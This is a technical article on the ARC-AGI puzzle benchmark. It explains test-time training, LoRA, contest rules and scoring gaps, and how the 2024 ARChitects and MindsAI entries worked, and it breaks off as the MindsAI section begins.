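# Test-time training on ARC-AGI and whether its scores can be compared with those of frozen language models

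## The puzzles, the test sets and what it means to train on a task

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a collection of visual puzzles for measuring how well a person or machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted to test the ability to learn new skills rather than the skills a solver already has, so each puzzle has its own rule and requires only elementary notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs contests on the puzzles and publishes the scores of commercial AI models. In 2025 it released a harder version in the same format, called ARC-AGI-2, and the 2019 puzzles became known as ARC-AGI-1.

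The contests produced scores that are hard to compare. Some of the strongest entries kept training a language model during the test, using the examples that came with each puzzle. The commercial models listed beside them were tested without further training, so their weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output) did not change. Whether the two kinds of score measure the same thing depends a good deal on what information each puzzle includes and how the extra training uses it.

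### One task

Each puzzle, called a task, contains demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs for which the solver must produce the output grids. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum number of demonstration pairs as two and the median as three. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, normally displayed as colours. The solver must choose the output's height and width as well as fill in its cells. It has two attempts at each test input, and only an exact match counts.

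ARC Prize's *Official Guide* includes a task with 2-by-2 grids in which 0 is the background.

| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell, so the answer is a grid of 8s. Even here, the test input differs from the demonstrations, none of which contains an 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right. A solver that had learned to "copy whatever colour is in the left-hand column" would match all three demonstration pairs but get the test wrong.

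Real tasks use larger grids and less obvious rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in the newer version where several rules interact, and others where the solver must infer from the task what a shape symbolises. In one of these symbolic tasks, rectangles with holes show which colour to give other shapes with the same number of holes.

Scoring rules can also differ. Under the 2019 definition, a solver gets credit for a task only if every test output is right. The contest scoring averages over test outputs, so one correct answer out of two earns half a point. The difference in scores is small because most tasks have a single test input.

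### The test sets and who can see them

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Learning the format; training systems | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Researchers' own testing | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models; running standings in the 2025 contest | ARC Prize, and outside companies whose servers receive the tasks |
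| Private | 100 | 120 | Final contest ranking | A few trusted parties |

The counts come from ARC Prize's own pages, *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 400 for the ARC-AGI-2 training set, the number carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

The semi-private set, which dates from mid-2024, exists because commercial models run on their makers' servers. Anyone testing one has to send it the tasks through an API (a connection through which outside programs send requests). ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain this data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. The private tasks stay on the contest's own machines, where entries run without internet access.

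Even when test tasks are kept secret, each score reveals a little about them. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them over that time. A team that keeps whichever changes raise its score may end up fitting its system to those particular 100 tasks.

The public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 have also generally proved easier than the private ones, so a system's public and private scores are not interchangeable, even without a leak. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested candidate tasks on 407 people and divided the tasks among three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. When ARC Prize verifies a result, it therefore accepts a gap of up to 10 points between public and semi-private scores for ARC-AGI-1,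 but only 3 points for ARC-AGI-2.

### Frozen models

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed during the test. This was the normal way to use a language model when the contests began, and it doesn't prevent the model from using the demonstration pairs, since they are in its prompt. The tester writes each grid as rows of digits, puts the pairs first and the test input last, and the model continues the text with an output grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, write this as

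$$\hat{y} \sim \text{LM}(\,\cdot \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x_{\text{test}})$$

where the $x$'s are input grids, the $y$'s are output grids and $K$ is the number of demonstration pairs. The name for this is in-context learning. Whatever the model extracts from the pairs exists only in its intermediate calculations for that one prompt, and the next task starts from nothing.

Frozen models can differ widely in how much computing they do. A frozen model can generate many thousands of tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, in ARC prompts often a single cell) before it returns a grid, and its operator can run it hundreds of times and choose among the answers. ARC Prize's usual test of commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 is simpler. The model receives the task and returns a grid, without code execution, web search or other tools.

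### Transduction and induction

There are two routes from the pairs to an answer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, define induction as first finding a function $f$ that turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs, and then computing $f(x_{\text{test}})$. In their system $f$ is a Python program. Transduction skips the function and predicts the output grid directly. They trained one network for each, and the difference shows in what each network learned to assign high probability to:

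$$\text{transduction loss} = -\log t_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}})$$

$$\text{induction loss} = -\log i_\theta(f \mid x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}})$$

averaged over a large stock of practice problems with known answers. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $t_\theta$ and $i_\theta$ for the probabilities that the two networks output, and "train" marks the demonstration pairs. The loss is small when the network gives the right grid, or the right program, a high probability.

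With induction, a computer can run a candidate program on the demonstration pairs and reject it if it fails. A wrong program can still pass, as the left-hand-column rule above would, and Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the pairs gave a wrong test output. Transduction always yields some answer but offers no such check. Cole and Osman (2025) still preferred it in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, arguing that writing a correct general program is usually harder than producing the grid, for people as well as for models. Most contestants who retrained their models during the test also used transduction.

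### Test-time training on one task

Test-time training means updating a model's weights on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it is being tested on, before it answers. Training needs questions with known answers. The solver doesn't have the answer to the test input, so the method makes training questions from the demonstration pairs, whose answers are given.

In the 2-by-2 task, the first demonstration pair can be held out and its input used as a test input, with the second and third pairs as the demonstrations. The correct output, a grid of 1s, is known. The second and third pairs can each be held out in the same way. A task with $K$ pairs gives $K$ such exercises, so the median task gives three.

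Augmentation then multiplies these three exercises. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections. Applying each of them to the exercises gives $3 \times 8 = 24$. Every grid in an exercise must be transformed in the same way for the puzzle to stay consistent. If objects fall downwards in the original task, for example, they fall sideways in every grid of a copy rotated by 90 degrees. Cole and Osman also shuffle the order of the demonstration pairs, which doubles the 24 exercises to 48 for a task with three pairs, and randomly exchange the colours throughout each exercise. Ten colours can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the limit becomes computing time. Akyürek and colleagues stop at 250 exercises per task.

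In the small example, some of the rotated exercises have their coloured cell at the bottom right, and some of the recoloured ones contain an 8. The test input differed from the demonstrations in these same two ways. A model that had settled on the left-hand column would now get exercises wrong and incur a loss.

The training itself starts from the weights $\theta_0$ that the model had before the task and lowers the total loss on the exercises,

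$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{j=1}^{K} -\log p_\theta\big(\,t(y_j) \;\big|\; \{(t(x_k), t(y_k))\}_{k \neq j},\; t(x_j)\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of transformations, $j$ numbers the held-out pair and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct output. Gradient descent computes the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise $L$ fastest and moves them a short way in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, with $\eta$ setting the length of the step. In practice the computer takes these steps on a few exercises at a time. Nobody runs this until the loss reaches its minimum. Akyürek and colleagues go through the exercises twice. They also found a modest gain from adding a loss on the output grids of the demonstrations inside each exercise, beyond the held-out one.

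The model with the new weights then receives the ordinary prompt, which contains all the demonstration pairs followed by the test input, and predicts the output. It therefore still uses in-context learning in addition to the training. Many entries run the model on several rotated or reflected versions of the task, reverse the transformation on each answer, and submit the two most frequent grids as the two attempts. This voting does not change the weights, so a frozen model can use it as well, and a comparison meant to isolate the effect of training has to include it on both sides or on neither. The program restores the original weights $\theta_0$ before the next task.

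The training never uses the test output, and in the procedure above it doesn't use the test input either. The exercises come entirely from the demonstration pairs, which a frozen model also has in its prompt. Test-time training therefore adds computation and a different way of using the same few grids, but no information about the task that the frozen model lacks.

Akyürek and colleagues tested which parts of the recipe matter by removing them one at a time. They used a model with one billion weights and 80 tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, of which the complete procedure solved 29. It solved 16 fewer without the augmentations, and 11 fewer when the model was trained on each pair by itself, with no other pairs in the prompt. These are small numbers from a single set of tasks, and the team had also chosen its settings on the same 80, which it lists as a possible source of bias.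 But the losses are large enough that the full method probably does outperform these cut-down versions.

### LoRA

Changing every weight of a large model for every task takes a lot of memory. Many entries therefore use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights untouched and trains small added matrices. A language model's weights sit mostly in large matrices. For such a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA substitutes

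$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) Gradient descent adjusts only $A$ and $B$. With 4,096 rows and columns, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 128, the value in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, $A$ and $B$ together have about 1.05 million, a sixteenth as many.

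Deleting $A$ and $B$ after a task restores the original model, because training never changed $W$. By default, the team trained a new pair of matrices for each task. When they instead trained one shared set on the exercises from all the tasks, the model solved 7 fewer of the 80 tasks. They suggest that ARC tasks are so similar in format that the updates for one interfere with those for another. Test-time training does not require LoRA, and some contestants have updated all the weights instead.

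### Domain training

Test-time training differs from domain training, which is training on ARC or ARC-like tasks before the test begins. The public training sets exist partly for domain training, and researchers have generated many more tasks like them. Li and colleagues wrote between 100 and 160 programs by hand, each of which solves one public training task and generates new inputs for it. They then used language models to vary and recombine these programs into 400,000 new problems. Training on such problems makes a model generally familiar with grids, objects and the kinds of rules common in these puzzles, and the resulting weights are used for every task in the test. Test-time training changes the weights using one task's own demonstration pairs, and the changes normally last only until the model has answered that task.

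A system can train on ARC-like puzzles before the test, update its weights during the test, or do both. Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on synthetic tasks distinct from the test tasks, then applied test-time training. If they had stopped after the first stage, the models would have been frozen but would still have had a great deal of ARC practice. A frozen score is one obtained without weight updates during the test, and an adapted score is one obtained with them, regardless of how many ARC-like puzzles the model trained on beforehand.

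## From program search to the 2024 contest rules

The first strong results on ARC came from programs without a language model, so the question of whether a model was frozen or adapted did not yet arise. In 2020 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran the first ARC competition on 100 private tasks. Johan Sokrates Wind won it under the name icecuber, with a score that Chollet and colleagues give as 20%. His program used brute-force induction. Without a neural network to guide the search, it tried combinations of a fixed set of grid operations, such as cropping to an object or reflecting a grid, on the demonstration pairs. When a combination produced the right outputs, the program applied it to the test input.

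Brute-force search can only find short programs. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 sequences of two operations and 100 million of four. Short programs still solved many of these tasks. ARC Prize (2024) reported that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one entry from 2020, and that all the 2020 entries had used some form of brute-force search.

Language models did far worse at first. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 0% when given the tasks directly in its prompt. By the end of 2023, the best score on the private tasks was still only 33%, or 34% according to some of ARC Prize's own pages. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, notes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that an ensemble of the two best methods from 2020 had already scored 31%.

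The method behind the best score had changed, though. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman first used test-time training on ARC in 2023, and they write that an early version of their system won that year's ARCathon, a contest Chollet ran with Lab42, a nonprofit laboratory in Davos. Their team, MindsAI, also held the 34% record when ARC Prize opened its contest in June 2024, so the score new contestants had to beat very probably already relied on test-time training.

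### Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o

About a week after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a much better result for a frozen model. He used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

According to Mitchell, Greenblatt wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that showed each grid as an image and in several text formats, and included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o used this prompt to generate about 5,000 Python programs for each task. Greenblatt's system selected the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o how each program's output differed from the correct one. GPT-4o then produced about 3,000 revised programs. The system chose its answers to the test input by majority vote among the programs that got the demonstrations right.

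Greenblatt's system uses the demonstration pairs both to identify wrong programs and to show GPT-4o the errors in programs that almost work, so that it can revise them. Test-time training also gets an error signal from the demonstration pairs, but uses it to update the model's weights instead of adding it to the next prompt.

Greenblatt first reported about 50% on a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris announced this as a new record. Both had confused the public tasks with the private ones, on which MindsAI had scored 34%. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave the verified scores as 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set.

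According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the 43% came from 2,048 programs per task. Greenblatt had also measured how accuracy changed with the number of programs $k$, and found roughly

$$\text{accuracy}(k) \approx a + b \log_2 k$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that he could read off his results. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same $b$ points, so going from 2,048 programs to 4,096 gains no more than going from 1,024 to 2,048 did, and the extra programs cost twice as much.

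With ARC Prize's ordinary prompt and no search, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set, 38 points below its score with search. The model was frozen in both cases, so any comparison between adapted and frozen systems depends heavily on how much search the frozen model gets.

Mitchell thought that the method violated the spirit of ARC. She compared it to a chess computer that wins by searching enormous numbers of moves, whereas a good human player understands the kind of position and searches very little. It wasn't clear to her that Greenblatt's system did any abstraction at all. The steady gains from more samples partly support her view, since search improves in the same way. But ARC Prize estimated that blind search would need more than 100 million programs per task to beat the benchmark, while GPT-4o reached 43% with about 2,000. These numbers are for different levels of performance, so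 their ratio means little, but GPT-4o was clearly proposing much better programs than a blind search would.

She had similar doubts about MindsAI, whose score had risen from 34% to 43% over several months. As far as she could tell, most of the rise came from extra compute. If she is right, the objection applies to both frozen and adapted systems.

### What the Kaggle rules excluded

Greenblatt could not enter his system in the main 2024 contest, which ran on Kaggle. Each entry had up to 12 hours on one P100 graphics processor, without internet access, to attempt 100 private tasks. Teams had to publish their code to collect prize money.

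The internet rule had the largest effect on who could compete. It excluded GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, which are available only through an API. Contestants could use models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 3. The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) responded to critics that the rule was meant to prevent cheating and contamination. An entry with internet access could send the private tasks to someone outside.

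A P100 on Kaggle has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limited the size of the downloadable models contestants could use. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights fills that memory before any computation starts, and training needs more memory than answering does. Contestants had to choose a smaller model or store the weights at lower precision.

Twelve hours for 100 tasks comes to a little over seven minutes per task, which must cover any test-time training as well as the prediction. Greenblatt's search was also too slow for this limit. The previous contest had allowed only five hours on a weaker processor, and ARC Prize extended the time because the 34% system had used all of it. It kept a limit because Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a brute-force search with unlimited computing could score well without being efficient.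 The organisers also acknowledged that hosting costs money and that they had "to pick a starting line somewhere".

These limits applied only while an entry was running. Beforehand, a team could spend weeks on domain training, using any machines it could afford, and then upload the finished weights.

The private tasks also prevented models from benefiting from memorized solutions. Many language models have trained on material from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The site contains solutions to the public evaluation tasks and programs from earlier contests, so a high public score may come partly from memory. ARC Prize (2024) wrote in September that it had also reduced the number of submissions per day to limit what teams could learn from repeated scores.

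The rules neither required nor prohibited weight updates, but the contest conditions favoured them. A contestant running a small model on the contest machine had access to its weights and several minutes per task to change them. The strongest commercial models, which might have done well without updates, could not take part. The rules alone would have filled the contest with small, locally run models, so the success of test-time training on Kaggle is weak evidence about how it compares with the best frozen models.

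### The second leaderboard

ARC Prize wanted scores for the commercial models too, and in June 2024 it opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub.

| | Kaggle contest | ARC-AGI-Pub |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and commercial models | No | Yes |
| Computing limit | One P100 for 12 hours | No fixed hardware; $10,000 in running costs |
| Approximate budget | $10 | Up to $10,000 |
| Tasks | 100 private | 400 public, 100 semi-private |
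| Code | Public before any prize | Public |
| Prizes | Yes | None, but up to $2,500 of verification costs repaid |

The budget figures come from Chollet and colleagues. Ten dollars for 100 tasks is 10 cents per task. An ARC-AGI-Pub entry that spread $10,000 over all 500 tasks could spend $20 on each, or 200 times as much. If it spent the whole sum on the 100 semi-private tasks, the ratio would be 1,000. These figures are upper limits, though one entry apparently exceeded them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Greenblatt's 43% with a cost of $40,000, four times the maximum, and gives no breakdown that would explain the difference.

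Because these budgets differ so much, a higher score on ARC-AGI-Pub does not by itself indicate a better method. ARC Prize made much the same point in September 2024 when discussing OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The organisers argued that once systems can use varying amounts of computing during a test, a comparison has to include efficiency as well as accuracy.

ARC-AGI-Pub was open to both adapted and frozen systems. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists two new top entries, one of them a joint system from Cornell and MIT that used test-time training. The scores on this leaderboard therefore do not all come from frozen models.

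Every entry received both a public and a semi-private score, and ARC Prize treated a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting to the public tasks. These were the first results:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o with search | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| icecuber, the 2020 winner | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
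| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

The icecuber result shows how hard such a gap is to interpret. Chance can hardly explain it. If each set were a random sample of equally hard tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{400} + \frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{100}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points, and the actual gap is almost five times that. Nor could the program have absorbed published solutions the way a language model can, since it contained no language model. Wind may have shaped his operations around the public tasks, or the public tasks may simply be easier. ARC Prize listed both possibilities and did not claim to know which was right. Since the public tasks did generally prove easier, some of the gap presumably has nothing to do with overfitting.

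The 10-point threshold is also crude. For a system that scores around 45% on both sets, the same formula gives a standard error of about 5.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap above 10 points about 7% of the time. A model that scores 9% on the public set, like GPT-4o, cannot show a drop of 10 points however much it has memorised. ARC Prize also doesn't seem to have applied the threshold strictly. It listed the Cornell and MIT system, which scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private set, a gap of more than 15 points.

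### Why MindsAI's 55.5% won no prize

MindsAI led the Kaggle contest for most of its run. The team, which Michael Hodel had joined, was the first to pass 40%, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* reported that summer. It had reached 46% by mid-September and finished with 55.5%, using test-time training. The ARChitects had the next-highest final score, 53.5%.

Submissions closed on 10 November. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) gave teams until 24 November to publish their code and required publication for prizes and a place on the leaderboard. MindsAI did not publish its code. The ARChitects won the first prize of $25,000, and nobody won the $600,000 Grand Prize, which required a score of 85%.

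MindsAI gave up $25,000 to keep its code private. ARC Prize conceded that its incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups. It knew of at least seven that had shifted their priorities towards ARC. A company that hopes to build on a method may well value secrecy more than a prize of that size.

Because of the open-code rule, the 2024 contest has two top scores. The official results page, which Chollet and colleagues link to their technical report, begins with the ARChitects' 53.5% and omits MindsAI. But ARC Prize used MindsAI's score when it announced that the state of the art had risen from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. MindsAI's score was the highest anyone achieved in the contest, while the ARChitects' was the highest that outsiders could reproduce. The difference of about two tasks in 100 is too small to establish that MindsAI had the better method. Cole and Osman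 later claimed 58% on the private set.

Secrecy also meant that a careful reader could be wrong about how the leading ARC system worked. Mitchell had to rely on interviews and podcasts, and she understood it to be a model that wrote programs (induction). She expected the contest rules to bring out the details eventually. Cole and Osman published their paper only in June 2025, seven months after submissions closed, and they describe a model that predicts the output grid directly (transduction).

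The rule worked as ARC Prize had intended for the teams that accepted the prize money. All five prize-winning entries came with public code, and the ARChitects' release gave other researchers a test-time training system that had scored almost as high as MindsAI's. MindsAI came third in 2025, and Chollet and colleagues report that all of that year's winning solutions are open source. In 2024, a team could see its leaderboard position before deciding whether to publish its code. The 2026 rules require teams to release their code before they receive their official private scores.

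## The 2024 entries that retrained a model on each task

Three of the four highest-scoring teams in the 2024 Kaggle contest retrained a language model on each private task: MindsAI (55.5%), the ARChitects (53.5%) and Guillermo Barbadillo (40%). The fourth, alijs, also scored 40%, using brute-force program search according to Chollet and colleagues. The three retraining teams also used methods for generating and choosing answers that would work with a frozen model, so their scores do not measure the effect of test-time training alone.

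### The ARChitects' model and its training data

Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz and David Hartmann of the computing company Lambda formed the ARChitects team. *The LLM ARChitect* (2024) describes their entry, which uses transduction. They started with Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, a downloadable Nvidia model with eight billion weights. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion weights also worked well.

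The ARChitects ran their entry on two T4 graphics processors, although Chollet and colleagues describe the contest machine as having a single P100. Either way, training and prediction had to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory. The team stored the original weights at four bits each, which shrinks eight billion of them to about four gigabytes and leaves room for LoRA training.

They also reduced the model's vocabulary. Ordinary language models often merge neighbouring digits into one token, so a row of cells such as 1 2 3 might become a single token. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes a later version of the system that keeps 64 of the original 120,000 or more tokens. These are the ten digits, 48 letters, a line break, markers for "input" and "output", and three tokens for starting, ending and padding a text. The contest model kept 77, according to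 its model card, *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-ARChitects-Full-bnb-4bit*.

With one token per cell, the largest possible grid takes 900 tokens plus 30 line breaks. A task with three demonstration pairs, one test input and one test output contains eight grids, or 7,440 tokens at most. The team required a model to handle at least 8,000 tokens, which is just enough. The program also places the alphabet in front of each task. The letters have no meaning in the puzzles, but adding them slightly improved the scores. Franzen and colleagues believe that the model learns to use the extra positions for intermediate calculations.

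The domain training drew on RE-ARC, a collection of programs by Michael Hodel that generate fresh examples for each of the 400 public training tasks. *The LLM ARChitect* describes first training on RE-ARC and 75% of a public ARC set, presumably the evaluation set, since Chollet and colleagues credit the team with 72.5 out of 100 tasks from that set. According to the model card, the version that scored 53.5% was trained on the public evaluation set. The contest allowed this, but it means nobody can use the public evaluation tasks to test that model.

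### LoRA training during the test

The ARChitects then trained LoRA matrices on augmented versions of each task's demonstration pairs. They computed the loss on every output grid in an exercise except the first, which no solver could predict without seeing an example. They excluded the input grids because the model never has to predict one.

In the later version, described in the 2025 paper, domain training used LoRA matrices of rank 256 and took 98 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. During the test, the program used rank 32 and trained for 64 steps, with one exercise per step. This took 51 seconds per task on an RTX 4090, a gaming processor. Franzen and colleagues found that varying the training settings made only a marginal difference.

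### Searching for probable grids

A language model writes a grid one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a task $p$ and a candidate output $s$ with tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the probability of the whole grid is the product

$$\hat{P}(s \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{P}(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}, p)$$

The simplest way to get an answer is to take the most probable token at every step. One wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong, and the model predicts the remaining cells from a sequence that includes the error. Sampling tokens at random gives more variety, but it may produce the same grid many times and miss another that is nearly as probable.

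The ARChitects used depth-first search instead. The program follows one partial grid to its end, then returns to the last cell where another colour was possible and tries that colour. It abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below a threshold $T$, which was 9% in the later version.

Suppose the model is almost certain of every cell except two. At the first uncertain cell, it gives red a probability of 0.7 and blue 0.25. The search follows both and drops the other colours, which share 0.05. After blue, the model gives green a probability of 0.8 and grey 0.2 at the second uncertain cell. The blue-green grid has a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the search keeps it. The blue-grey grid has 0.05, so the search drops it. A program that always took the most probable token would have chosen red at the first cell and never found the blue-green grid.

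The probabilities of all possible grids add up to at most 1, so no more than 11 can exceed 9% for a given version of a task. The program repeats the search on 16 versions, undoes each rotation or recolouring, and merges identical answers. In the 2025 experiments this left 9.3 candidates per task on average.

### Choosing two answers

The solver can submit only two of these candidates. The ARChitects used the same model again, this time to score them. For each candidate the program computes its probability under several versions of the task and multiplies the results:

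$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \hat{P}\big(\phi_j(s) \mid \phi_j(p)\big)$$

Here $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_m$ are the transformations, each applied to both the task and the candidate. The two highest-scoring candidates become the two attempts.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Candidate B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.048 |

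Candidate A leads on the first version of the task, but B's product is eight times as large because B stays fairly probable when the task is rotated or recoloured. B also has the higher average here, but the two rules can disagree. If A's probabilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, A would win on the average, 0.40 to 0.37, but lose on the product, which would be only 0.0036.

A language model gives the same grid different probabilities in different versions of a task, whereas a perfect solver would not, since the puzzle has not changed. This is partly because the model writes the grid from the top left, where the right colour may depend on cells it has yet to work out, and it can't change a cell once it has written it. Rotating the task puts a different corner first, so the model may give an error a high probability in one orientation and a low one in another.

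Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for multiplying. Write $\hat{P}_j(s)$ for the probability of $s$ under version $j$, and define a combined distribution

$$\bar{P}(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{j=1}^{m} \hat{P}_j(s)^{1/m}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This ranks candidates in the same order as the plain product. The distance from the true distribution $P$ is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s) \log \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$, which is zero when $Q$ equals $P$. Then

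$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar{P}) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}_j) + \log Z$$

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the ordinary averages add up to 1, so $Z$ is at most 1 and $\log Z$ is zero or negative. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the versions are on average, and its advantage grows as the versions disagree more.

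The theorem doesn't show that multiplying beats averaging or the best single version, and multiplying lets one very low probability eliminate a correct grid. But multiplying worked better in experiments on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Given the same candidates, the product rule chose correctly for 71.6% of tasks, the average for 66.6%, and the highest probability under any one version for 63.5%.

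### What each step added

Franzen and colleagues added the parts of the later system one after another and measured the score on the public evaluation set each time.

| System | Llama, 3 billion weights | Minitron, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-trained model, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + samples from 16 versions of the task | 52.9% | 62.5% |
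| + choice by product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26 points, and the three later steps added another 27. A frozen model could use those three steps too, but how much it would gain is unclear because the team measured the steps in only one order and never applied the last three to a model without test-time training. The search and the product rule would add little to a model that seldom gives the correct grid any appreciable probability.

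A separate comparison covers different ways of generating candidates, all with test-time training and choice by product:

| Method | Correct grid among the candidates | Candidates per task | Correct grid chosen | Hours for 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 70.8% | 6.7 | 67.6% | 18.9 |
| Four random samples per version | 77.3% | 17.6 | 70.8% | 58.9 |
| Beam search, four beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 71.6% | 71.7 |
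| Depth-first search, $T$ = 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 71.6% | 20.8 |
| Depth-first search, $T$ = 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 71.8% | 134.7 |

Beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial grids in parallel, matched depth-first search but took more than three times as long. Some of that difference may come from the software, because the library the team otherwise used had no beam search. In the last two rows, lowering the threshold from 9% to 0.5% put the correct grid among the candidates for 30 more tasks, but the final score rose by less than one task because the selection rule could not pick the right answer out of so many wrong ones.

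The search and selection steps also worked outside ARC. Franzen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles and used no test-time training, since the rules of Sudoku never change. The model solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles, and the product rule selected the correct solution whenever it was among the candidates. An ARC answer is harder to check than a filled Sudoku grid, so one shouldn't expect the product rule to be as reliable on ARC.

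### Why 71.6% is not a private-set score

The 71.6% score corresponds to 286.5 of the 400 public evaluation tasks and is well above the human average of 60.2% that the paper cites for the same set. The run took 20 hours and 50 minutes on one RTX 4090. At the rental price of 36 cents an hour that Franzen and colleagues assume, the run costs $7.50, or 1.9 cents per task. That cost includes test-time training, search and selection, but not the 98 hours of domain training.

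For this version the team restricted domain training to RE-ARC. Other collections of ARC-like puzzles might contain tasks similar to those in the evaluation set, which would make the test easier than intended. The contest model had trained on the public evaluation tasks, and the restriction also made them usable as a test again.

But the result is weak evidence of how the system would do on the private set. The 2024 version solved 72.5 of 100 public evaluation tasks and 53.5 of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of it is probably because the public tasks are easier and have published solutions. Franzen and colleagues also compared thresholds and selection rules on the same 400 tasks they used for the final reported score. With unchanged settings, they obtained 73.3% on ConceptARC, another public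 collection. This suggests that they had not merely tuned the system to one set of puzzles, but it is not evidence of how the system would do on harder ones.

Subtracting 19 points from the new score would also be wrong, because the later model had different training data and the paper reports no private-set result for it. The ARChitects' only private-set score from 2024 is 53.5%.

### MindsAI's system

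MindsAI's approach is older than the ARChitects', and Cole and Osman give the fullest account of it. Their experiments use LongT5, a version of Google's T5 language model for long texts. Chollet and colleagues describe the model in MindsAI's 2024 entry as one of Salesforce's T5 series, so it may have been a different T5 model.

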